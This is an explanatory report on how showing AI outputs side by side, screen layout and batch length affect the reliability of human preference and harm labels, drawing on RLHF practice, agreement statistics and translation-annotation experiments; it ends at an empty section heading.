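# How reviewing many AI outputs together affects the reliability of human preference and harm labels

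## What does it mean to label AI outputs in batches?

Human annotation of AI outputs means asking people to judge what an AI system has produced. Developers use the judgements to train the system and to compare it with others. An annotator is anyone a developer pays or recruits to make these judgements, and an item is whatever receives a label, such as one AI answer, a pair of answers or a single post. Annotators often see several answers on one screen, and they may judge dozens of items in a task and hundreds in a working day. Each of these conditions could change the labels. Few experiments test this directly on judgements of AI answers, so much of the evidence comes from related fields such as translation rating, hate-speech labelling, search evaluation, survey research and radiology.

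A preference label records which of two or more AI answers a person judged best. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and answer A recommends cold water and detergent while answer B recommends a hot iron. An annotator who clicks "A is better" has given a preference label. A harm label records whether a person judged an output harmful, hateful, offensive or unsafe, either as a yes or no or on a scale. For example, an annotator might tick "yes" beside "gives harmful advice" when a chatbot tells someone with a headache to take three times the dose printed on the packet. A preference label is relative, so A can beat B and still be a poor answer, whereas a harm label is meant to hold regardless of what else is on the screen.

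Preference labels usually reach an AI system by way of a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the simplest version in four steps. Annotators rank outputs, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, they fit a reward model to the result, and they then adjust the AI system so that it produces higher-scoring answers. The usual formula for the fitting is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

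P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so a preference that annotators share, such as one for long answers, also affects the scores. The same formula can rank whole models. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, compared every pair of six models on 50 prompts, collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators and ranked the models with a single Bradley-Terry fit.

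### Three meanings of "together"

The phrase "reviewed together" can refer to set size, to layout, or to the length of a batch or session.

Set size, written k, is the number of answers shown side by side on one screen. A comparison of two answers has k = 2, and a ranking of nine has k = 9.

Layout concerns which questions or items share a page. In the human check for *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, annotators saw one scenario with a list of 20 attributes, marked each as relevant or not, and submitted all 20 decisions before seeing the next scenario. They made these judgements side by side, although they had no rival answers to compare. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real posts from question-and-answer platforms, put only two questions on a page. Annotators saw two answers and chose which looked more like the work of a real user and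 which they would like or endorse. They were told to treat the questions as separate. Any difficulty in doing so with both questions in view would come from layout, since k is 2 whether or not the questions share a page.

A batch is the series of items that one annotator receives as a single task, and a session is one unbroken stretch of work, which may include several batches. The two are easy to confuse in published descriptions. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, an older dataset. These figures are totals per person, so they don't show how the work was divided into batches or sessions. Someone could finish 26 conversations in an afternoon or over a month, and tiredness would be a concern only if they did them all in an afternoon.

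Findings about one of these arrangements do not carry over to the others, because each could help or harm reliability in different ways. A larger set gives the annotator more outputs to compare, but also more to keep in mind at once. When many questions share a page, the answer to one can influence the next. A long session brings practice, boredom and fatigue. For example, an experiment showing that people rate more consistently with five answers on screen would not show how they rate in their fourth hour.

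In practice, the arrangements are also hard to separate, because putting more answers on each screen means fewer screens for the same amount of reading. An annotator with time to read 36 answers can produce 18 comparisons from 18 screens of two, 54 from nine screens of four (each ranking of four contains six pairs), or 144 from four screens of nine. If label quality changes when a developer raises k, the cause could be either the larger screens or the shorter series.

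### A labelling screen in 2022 and since

The best-documented older example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors labelled its outputs and reproduces the screens they used. Annotators worked on each prompt in two stages. In the first, they saw the user's instruction beside a single output, gave that output an overall score from 1 to 7, and answered a column of yes/no questions, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. At the top of the page were buttons to submit or skip, a page counter (3 of 11 in the screenshot) and a running clock.

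In the second stage, the annotator saw all the outputs for the prompt again, this time together, and sorted them into columns from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties where two outputs seemed about equally good. For the reward model's training data, annotators ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. The stated reason was speed. One ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, although comparisons from the same ranking are not independent.

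InstructGPT labelers gave harm labels with one output in view and preference rankings with the whole set in view. The size of the set could therefore affect the rankings directly, but it could affect the harm labels only through labelers' memory of the outputs they had already seen for that prompt. Labelers had also just scored every output individually before ranking them, which is a different task from ranking nine outputs they hadn't read.

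Annotators usually compare responses in pairs, though practice varies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of more than 40,000 samples from NVIDIA. Its annotators compared two responses and either chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" with no middle option, or declared neither response valid. They also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each sample independently. The team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the dataset has little to offer on harm labels.

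Larger sets are also still in use. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 participants each saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each prompt. After each ranking, they rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) follows a procedure similar to InstructGPT's, in which labelers judged safety one response at a time and preference side by side. Its annotators first scored each response by itself for factual grounding, safety and format, then compared the responses.

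Smaller interface choices affect what a label can express. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists interfaces that range from a thumbs up or down on one answer to picking a favourite among several images. It also contrasts a five-point scale that permits "about the same" with an eight-point scale that forces annotators to choose even when they have no preference. *WorldJen* locked its voting buttons until both videos had played for ten seconds.

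### Noise, shift and validity

A label can be wrong because of random error, because of a systematic shift, or because it measures something other than what the developer wanted. Collecting more labels reduces only the effect of random error.

Random error pushes labels in no consistent direction, so a person torn between two similar answers may pick A today and B next week. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions on a five-point scale. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where the first judgement had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, and the 68% is uncertain by at least ten points either way. The researchers responded by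 keeping only the "much better" judgements for their reward model, which removes the noisiest labels but also many of the close calls on which a reward model might most need guidance.

A systematic shift moves labels in one direction, and extra labels from the same source repeat it. HelpSteer3-Preference may contain an example. Annotators from one vendor graded the general, science and coding samples, and their grades cluster around "better" in both directions. Annotators from a second vendor graded the multilingual samples, and their grades cluster near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

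The same behaviour can cause random or systematic error, depending on the set-up. For example, a tired annotator might always click the left-hand answer. If software shuffles the sides, these clicks add random error and make it harder to detect a difference between the models. If one model's answers are always on the left, the clicks bias the comparison in that model's favour.

A label is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, at first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the text denigrated a protected class. Even if annotators had all imagined the same use and answered the original question consistently, their labels would still have recorded a guess.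 A preference label can also change meaning when the instructions change, even if the labelling interface stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Agreement between annotators doesn't establish whether their labels are valid. In the university lecture *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, Zhao (2026) warns that high agreement may mask biases the annotators share. Coyne adds that low agreement isn't always a problem. Annotators should agree when they stand in for the designers or report on a matter of fact, but when they represent a population with differing values, their disagreement may be what the labels should record.

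### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 outputs. Both label 10 "harmful" and 80 "harmless". They disagree on the remaining 10, and each labels five of those "harmful". They agree on 90 of the 100 outputs, or 90%.

Much of that agreement would occur even if neither person read anything, because most of the labels are "harmless". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

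kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator said "harmful" 15 times and "harmless" 85 times. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "harmful" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of items and both say "harmless" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so they would agree on 74.5% of items by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

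Correcting for chance agreement matters in batch work because an annotator who has stopped reading can still have a high raw agreement rate. If the second annotator marks all 100 outputs "harmless", agreement falls only from 90% to 85%, but kappa falls to zero.

Kappa is also misleading when nearly every item belongs to one class. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use remembered preferences, had two annotators check its materials. On one question, the first accepted all 200 pairs and the second accepted 199, and kappa was 0. On another question, their agreement was slightly lower, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985, which implies that the labels were split roughly evenly. Some researchers therefore use free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories (50% for two categories), regardless of which labels people gave.

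| Case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attentive annotators (invented) | 90% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| One annotator marks everything harmless (invented) | 85% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 200 pairs against 199 accepted, *PairPref* | 99.5% | 0 | 0.99 |

Free-marginal kappa fixes the problem in the third case but gives the second a generous score, so readers need the counts behind the coefficient. Harmful outputs are often rare in ordinary use, and Ouyang and colleagues found that most of their yes/no categories occurred too rarely to show statistically significant differences between models.

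Measures of agreement on graded labels need to account for the size of each disagreement. Weighted kappa penalises a large gap between two grades more than a small one. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they calculated it after keeping only the three closest judgements on each sample and discarding samples where even those three were far apart, so it overstates how closely the annotators originally agreed. Mean absolute error is the average distance between an annotator's scores and reference scores. An annotator who gives 6, 2 and 4 where the reference scores are 5, 2 and 6 is off by 1, 0 and 2, for a mean absolute error of 1 point.

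Self-agreement compares a person's label with their later label on the same item, as in the three-day repeat above. Any of these formulas can be used to calculate it. It also directly checks for random error, because a difference in values between two people cannot explain why one person changed an answer.

### How much information a batch holds

Labels from one batch tend to resemble each other. The same person made them, in the same mood, with the same reading of the instructions. Fifty such labels therefore tell a developer less than fifty labels from fifty people. The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of an estimate:

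design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of labels in a cluster, such as a batch, and r is the correlation between labels in the same cluster. With m = 50 and r = 0.02, a correlation too weak to notice by eye, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Ten thousand labels then carry as much information as about 5,050 independent ones, and a confidence interval should be about 40% wider than one calculated as if the labels were independent.

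When clusters are large, even weak resemblance between labels in the same cluster can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Each annotator in *PrefDisco* gave 400 labels. If r were 0.02, the design effect would be 8.98, and 10,000 labels would carry as much information as about 1,100 independent ones. The formula assumes clusters of equal size and an estimate that averages over all labels, such as the share of outputs that people call harmful. A comparison between two models can lose less precision. If every annotator judges both models equally often, a harsh annotator is harsh on both, and most of the harshness cancels out.

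Labels can also cluster in more than one way at once. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank answers to 140 prompts, up to 20 prompts each. The error bars on one main result used standard errors clustered by rater, which account for similarity among one person's labels but not among different people's labels on the same prompt. As many as 140 people, on average, may have ranked the answers to each prompt. Leaving out this second kind of clustering matters little for a claim about those 140 prompts, but for a claim about prompts in general the error bars are probably too narrow.

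## Are ratings better when several answers are shown side by side?

Some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. An annotator who sees several answers at once may therefore rate them differently from one who sees each answer alone. Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people see the options together, and separate evaluation when each person sees only one.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, demonstrated the difference between joint and separate evaluation with two second-hand music dictionaries. He asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and planned to spend $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. When students saw only one dictionary, those who saw the 10,000-entry one offered more than those who saw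 the other. The evidence for that second gap was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between joint and separate evaluation was clear (p < 0.001).

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw one dictionary therefore priced it mostly by its cover, and the number of entries mattered only when they could compare it with another dictionary's. In a further study, students set a salary for a programmer, given the candidate's grade average and the number of programs the candidate had written in an unfamiliar computer language. They also rated how clear an idea they had of what each number meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. The candidate with better grades got higher offers when each student saw only one candidate, but students who saw both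 tended to offer more to the one with more programs. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with such reversals.

Some qualities of an AI answer are easy to judge alone, and others are hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which foods to avoid while taking a certain medicine. Answer A names two foods in tidy prose, and answer B names six in clumsy prose. An annotator who sees only A may not realise that it leaves out four foods, but anyone who sees only B will notice the clumsy prose. Annotators could therefore rate A higher when they see the answers separately, but B higher when they see them side by side.

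Joint evaluation, where people see the options side by side, gives them more information but doesn't always lead to a better judgement. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable. A Marginal Revolution post about his argument, *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), points out that a dictionary with 20,000 entries may be worse than a smaller one most of the time, because it takes longer to find a word in it. Comparison draws attention to differences between the options, whether or not they matter. With AI answers, one such difference could easily be length. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a dinner set of 24 intact pieces above a set of 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones when they saw one set at a time, but favoured the larger set when they saw both. A long answer with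 a few mistakes might gain from a side-by-side comparison in the same way.

### One to four translations on a screen

The most direct experiment on set size comes from machine translation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) varied the number of translations that professional translators saw at once. In error span annotation (ESA), the annotator highlights each error in a translation, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. The new version includes a written description for each band of scores and shows k translations of the same document side by side.

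The annotators scored English to Japanese translations of 38 documents, which contained 97 segments of roughly a paragraph each. Nine systems and a human translator supplied the translations. Two duplicates brought the total to twelve versions of each document, so they could be split evenly into sets of one, two, three or four per screen. Each annotator saw all twelve versions of a document at the same set size, and saw other documents at other set sizes, in random order. The panels were the same width at every set size, so larger sets didn't narrow the text. Two different groups of annotators did the whole task, which let the researchers compare one person's scores with another's.

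| Translations on screen (k) | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Self-disagreement | Ranking stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 0.797 |

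Both disagreement columns give mean absolute error on the 100-point scale, so lower is better. Self-disagreement compares one annotator's scores for two copies of the same translation. To measure ranking stability, the researchers repeatedly ranked the ten systems using a random 10% to 90% of the scores and compared each result with the ranking from all the scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

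Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once (k = 3). This was the fastest setting, taking 31% less time per segment than showing one at a time, and it had the lowest disagreement between annotators and the highest stability. It also suited most of the annotators. When asked how many translations they could handle at once, two said two, three said three and one said four.

### How strong is the case for three?

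The fall in disagreement between annotators is the best-supported gain. The 99% confidence intervals (about one point either way) for k = 1 and k = 3 do not overlap. The intervals for k = 2 and k = 4 both overlap with the one for k = 1, so it is unclear whether those set sizes helped.

The other measures give less support. Self-disagreement was slightly higher at k = 3 than at k = 1, though well within the margin of error. It was clearly higher at k = 2 and lowest at k = 4. If seeing translations together helped annotators score consistently, two should have helped at least a little. The k = 4 result may also overstate consistency. If the software placed duplicates at random, a translation and its copy would share a screen in 3 of 11 cases at k = 4 and never at k = 1, and an annotator who notices the same text twice on one screen will naturally give it the same score. The stability figures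 hardly differ. Ignoring ties, they mean that partial and full data put between 89% and 91% of system pairs in the same order.

Annotators saved time partly because they marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment at k = 3 compared with 1.9 at k = 1. The time per marked error was 40.5 seconds at k = 1, 42.2 at k = 2 and 35.3 at k = 3, so the saving at k = 3 was 13% per error, compared with 31% per segment. Every system also had a higher average score at k = 2, 3 and 4 than at k = 1. The annotators may have missed errors when they had more to read. They may also have stopped marking an unusual phrase as an error once they saw the same choice in other translations. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't separate these possibilities.

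The time saved also depended on the material. For news, the time per segment fell from 81.1 seconds at k = 1 to 43.0 at k = 3. For screenshots of social media posts, it was 55.4 seconds at k = 1, 39.2 at k = 2, 55.7 at k = 3 and 42.7 at k = 4. There is no obvious reason why each post should take longer when three are shown together than when two or four are. The questionnaire received only six responses, so there were probably few annotators, and one or two people's habits could produce this pattern.

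Clearer instructions may help about as much as showing more translations together. In a smaller trial with different annotators, Zouhar and colleagues compared the older version of ESA with the new version at k = 1, where annotators still saw a single translation. The new version had clearer guidelines, a tutorial and the described score bands. Disagreement between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, close to the three-point fall between k = 1 and k = 3 in the main experiment.

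The comparison with Hsee's students is also inexact. In his separate groups, each student saw one dictionary and never learned about the other. At k = 1, the translators still saw all twelve versions of a document, one after another, and could go back and change earlier scores. The experiment therefore compares translations seen together with translations seen in succession. The effect could be larger for annotators who see only one answer to each prompt.

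### Calibration or copying?

Annotators gave more similar scores to translations on the same screen. With three translations per screen, scores differed by an average of 12.9 points within a screen and 17.8 points between screens. With one translation per screen, where every comparison is between screens, the average difference was 22.2 points.

Zouhar and colleagues define this quantity in two ways. In their table caption, it is the gap between model outputs on the same screen, which suggests different translations. In the text, it is the gap between scores for the same output. If the text were right, the 22.2 points at k = 1 would be a form of self-disagreement, but self-disagreement at k = 1 is 9.7 points in the main results. So the caption is probably correct, and the figures show how far apart annotators scored different translations.

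Zouhar and colleagues read the smaller gaps as a sign of consistency. An annotator's standard can shift between screens, for example if they are stricter after lunch, and this adds to the gap between translations on different screens. Translations on the same screen are all scored by the same standard. However, the gaps would also shrink if an annotator scored one translation carefully and then gave its neighbours nearly the same score, which might hide real differences.

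The system averages can partly show whether annotators squeezed their scores together, because shifts in an annotator's standard should mostly cancel out over many segments. The gap between the best and worst systems was 22.4 points at k = 1, 17.5 at k = 2, 18.7 at k = 3 and 16.5 at k = 4. Steadier standards alone should not shrink that gap, so annotators probably squeezed their scores together to some extent. The general rise in scores could also have narrowed the gap, since it left the best systems less room at the top of the scale.

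Using a narrower range of scores also makes annotators appear to agree more, because their scores can't be as far apart. Disagreement between annotators fell from 20.0 at k = 1 to 17.0 at k = 3, but the gap between the best and worst systems also fell, from 22.4 to 18.7. Disagreement therefore went from 89% of the gap to 91%. This rough comparison suggests that annotators at k = 3 were no better at telling good systems from bad ones. A cleaner test would be to plant a translation with a known serious error among good ones and measure whether it scores higher than when it is shown alone.

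The order of the systems changed little, except that the human translator rose from fifth of ten at k = 1 to third at k = 3 and k = 4. Comparison may have helped annotators see qualities in the human version that they had missed, as Hsee's account would predict, but the data don't show which position is right.

### Two translations, or three short texts

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats for evaluating Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in every format.

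Annotators agreed more when they saw translations side by side, though in most cases only slightly. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two annotators. For Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22 for single translations, 0.25 for side-by-side error marking and 0.24 for simple choices. For English to German, it was 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side formats did not significantly increase agreement among these experts. All the figures are low, so any format would still need a second or third opinion.

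Marking errors side by side had a much larger effect on each annotator's own consistency. When two translations of a sentence contain the same error, the annotator should mark it in both. For Chinese to English, annotators marked the same words in 27% of such cases when they saw the translations separately and in 68% when they saw them together. For English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. The side-by-side layout helps because an annotator who has just found an error in one translation can look for it in the other.

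Consistency also improved between translations that never appeared on the same screen, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards in general, which would be a form of carry-over from one screen to the next. A simpler possibility is that the annotators became more consistent because they had already rated these translations once and had another year of practice. The same people made the single-translation labels in 2023 and the side-by-side labels in 2024.

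Annotators also marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese to English translations when they saw them side by side. The researchers checked 50 segments from one system and found that annotators had left many of these errors unmarked when they saw the translation alone. Zouhar and colleagues, by contrast, found that annotators marked fewer errors in larger sets. The two experiments differ in languages, instructions and set sizes, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A developer who needs annotators to find every error can't assume that showing outputs side by side will help.

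An older experiment on short machine-written texts had workers compare up to three at a time (k = 3). *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) used 100 texts from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Three crowd workers judged each text by one of three methods. In the first, they graded a single text on a six-point scale. In the second, they scored a single text against a reference text on an open-ended scale, so a text twice as good got twice the reference's score. In the third, the new RankME method, they used the open-ended scale but scored the texts from all three systems relative to each other. The experiment also varied whether workers rated naturalness, overall quality and informativeness in one task or in separate tasks.

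The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean the scores give almost no information about the text. In each cell, the number before the slash is for questions answered in one task, and the number after it is for questions answered in separate tasks.

| Method | Naturalness | Overall quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, six-point scale | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
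| One text and a reference, open-ended scale | −0.03 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.11 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.82 |

The fairest test of showing the texts together is to compare the two open-ended methods. When each question was a separate task, RankME had higher agreement on all three questions, though the gain was only 0.03 for informativeness. When all the questions were in one task, RankME had higher agreement on naturalness and informativeness but lower agreement on overall quality. Separating the questions made a bigger difference than showing the texts together. Under RankME, separating them raised agreement on overall quality from 0.10 to 0.68.

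### Do neighbours and position change the score?

An answer may look worse beside a strong one and better beside a weak one, which is called a contrast effect. In the decoy effect, a related result from consumer research, a new option changes how people compare the existing ones. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found that adding a third option changed the reversals researchers usually find with two.

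Zouhar and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing the scores that a system's translation received on screens with different neighbours. Stronger neighbours lowered its score by about half a point on average, with the largest effect, 1.4 points, at k = 3. The researchers also suspected that similar neighbours would lower a score, because an annotator who has found an error in one translation knows what to look for in the next. But the effect of similar neighbours had no consistent direction, ranging from a rise of 0.4 points to a fall of 1.1. A translation's position on the screen barely changed the distribution of scores.

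These effects are small compared with the 18.7 points between the best and worst systems at k = 3, but not compared with the gaps between close rivals, such as the 0.6 points between the top two. Choosing neighbours at random prevents most of the distortion, because every system then appears beside strong and weak rivals about equally often. If a developer instead always showed a new model next to the weakest of its older models, even a one-point contrast effect would favour the new model every time.

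Zouhar and colleagues cite translation evaluations from 2011 to 2016 in which other researchers did find such effects. The type of label may explain the difference. In many of those evaluations, annotators ranked translations, and a translation's rank depends on the others it is compared with. A translation that is always compared with excellent ones will often rank last, even if annotators judge it accurately. A score tied to a written description, such as "needs light proofreading", gives annotators a standard that doesn't depend on the other translations.

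Song and colleagues' data fit this explanation. One set of GPT-4's English to German translations appeared in two pairings, once with another system and once with a human translation. In side-by-side error marking, the set scored almost the same in both (−0.29 and −0.31, where lower is better). This is a single case, but any side-by-side study could include the same kind of check with little extra work.

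Studies disagree about whether people favour the first or second answer in a pair. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 100, as text or as speech. Participants rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher, and the effect was similar for text and speech. They saw or heard the answers one after the other, so the second may have been fresher in memory. That may not apply when both answers stay on the screen together. The paper cites other studies that found a bias towards the first answer.

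Annotators may choose one side more often because its answers are better, so an uneven split between left and right doesn't prove position bias. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that annotators preferred answer A in 43% of comparisons and answer B in 37%. The same annotators had also rated each answer by itself and gave the top grade to A answers more often (23% against 16%), so the A answers were probably a little better. Without the individual ratings, or random assignment of answers to sides, the difference would have looked like position bias.

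### When ratings and choices disagree

Dsouza and Kovatchev's study is the closest to ordinary preference labelling, because the items were chatbot answers. It used 720 prompts, each with two answers, from a public dataset made by Anthropic. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, rated single answers from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw the same answers in pairs, chose the better one or neither, and rated how large the difference was.

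The study found that comparisons were not clearly more reliable than ratings, although many developers assume they are. Two annotators agreed on the preferred answer for 59% of prompts when they chose it directly, and for 54% when the researchers inferred it from single ratings. Kappa was 0.40 for the choices and 0.38 for the ratings. Weighted kappa was slightly higher for the grades given in single ratings (0.48) than for the size of the difference in comparisons (0.43).

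The same person's judgments also differed between the two formats. An annotator's ratings of single answers matched their direct choice for 60% of prompts. For another 28%, the annotator judged the answers tied in one format but preferred one of them in the other format. For the remaining 12%, the annotator rated one answer higher but chose the other.

Format doesn't explain all of this mismatch, because people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. In the three-day repeat described earlier, people favoured the same chatbot answer only 68% of the time. The tasks and annotators were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that random error could account for much of the mismatch. To separate random error from the effect of format, an experiment would need to repeat each format as well as switch between them. Dsouza and Kovatchev have some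 evidence of a real difference between formats. Of the items on which annotators strongly disagreed in one format, only about a quarter also produced strong disagreement in the other. A developer who discards "ambiguous" prompts based on pairwise choices may therefore discard different prompts than if they had used single ratings.

Rating formats can agree on which system is better but disagree about individual items. Song and colleagues compared ten pairs of translation systems, and all three formats favoured the same system in nine of them. The one exception was not statistically significant. For individual segments, however, single-translation error marking and simple choices gave the same result only about 55% of the time. One reason was that ties made up about 7% of results with single translations, compared with 16% to 19% for simple choices. Some of the small differences from single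 translations were probably false, since an annotator who marks a shared error in only one of two translations makes them seem to differ in quality. Averaging over hundreds of segments can reduce the effect of these false differences, but a reward model trained on individual comparisons learns from them too.

The strongest result in favour of comparisons comes from legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Then 51 lawyers judged the documents, scoring each one against a detailed list of expert-written criteria for some tasks and choosing the better document in each pair for others. The lawyers' choices favoured the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their scores, where chance is 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes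 for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a score.

The advantage of choices over scores looked much larger after the researchers combined the judgements on each task. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for choices and 0.15 for scores. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 choices per task, and with that many, even a modest tendency to choose the better document usually produces a clear majority. Combined results like these are therefore of little help in judging how far to trust one annotator's choice.

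The higher-quality documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the lower-quality documents to make them the longer ones, and asked lawyers to judge 300 of these new pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the advantage that choices had over chance. If that held for every comparison, the success rate without the help of length would be about 56%, barely above the rate for scores. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from length, which is very easy to see in a side-by-side comparison. The lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to favour longer documents, since a better legal analysis may need more words.

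The experiment also changed more than the number of documents on screen, because only the lawyers who scored documents, not those who compared them, had to follow a list of criteria. Documents of different quality received the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria, so the criteria may have been poorly suited to the differences the researchers created. To test set size, the researchers would have needed to ask for the same overall score with one document in view and with two.

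### What happens above four?

Developers use sets larger than four, as in InstructGPT's rankings of up to nine answers, but there appears to be no controlled test of whether larger sets make preference labels more or less reliable. In the text-generation contest described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowd workers used the RankME method to rank outputs from 21 systems, five at a time. Zouhar and colleagues mention K-Sort Arena, a public ranking of generative models in which people compare several outputs in each round. These projects show that people can compare several outputs at once, but to measure the effect of set size, researchers would have to give the same outputs to comparable annotators in smaller and larger sets.

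Song and colleagues recount that the main annual translation contest adopted rankings of five translations in 2007 because they gave better agreement than separate five-point scales. By 2016, the contest was also using scores from 0 to 100 for single translations, and it later added detailed error marking by experts. Another group argued in 2007 that annotators should compare only two translations at a time because this is simpler and more intuitive. This history is suggestive, but none of the contest's changes isolated the effect of how many translations were shown at once, because the scales, instructions and translation systems also changed.

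People's own accounts suggest that comparing answers becomes uncomfortable somewhere between three and ten answers. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024), 24 graduate students chose among nine AI-written versions of an email. One liked seeing all nine in a grid because they could look freely from one to another, while another found it "too much information". When the emails were in a long list, one participant complained that scrolling back to the first meant losing sight of the ninth. Gero and colleagues conclude that people usually need little support to read fewer than ten outputs.

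When people brought their own tasks, their limits varied even more. A participant studying trademark disputes thought ten outputs was about right and could not imagine looking at more than 20. A creative writer was happy to go through hundreds, but only a few at a time. Software can raise the limit. In another task, participants comparing 50 outputs from two models found more differences when the screen highlighted similar sentences. However, Gero and colleagues studied people exploring outputs or picking a favourite, and did not measure how reliable labels were. An annotator ranking nine answers has to put all of them in order, while someone who needs one good email can ignore the other eight.

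The length of the answers probably matters as much as their number. When annotators compared translations side by side, Song and colleagues found that they agreed most on the shortest segments. The segments averaged 32 English words in one language pair and 72 in the other, but a chatbot answer can run to several hundred. Three long answers could be harder to compare than nine short ones, so the recommendation of k = 3 for translations may not suit long answers.

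Dsouza and Kovatchev came closest to a controlled test for chatbot answers. They compared showing one answer with showing two and found no improvement in agreement. There seems to be no equivalent test with three or more answers, or for harm labels with any number of answers. Half of Dsouza and Kovatchev's prompts came from a collection designed to make chatbots harmless, but their annotators rated general quality. The other findings suggest that showing answers together could make harm labels either more or less reliable. An annotator who spots a dangerous instruction in one answer may be more likely to notice it in the next, just as Song and colleagues' translators marked shared errors more consistently. But a mildly harmful answer could also look acceptable beside a much worse one.

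## Does the layout of the screen change which outputs are called harmful?

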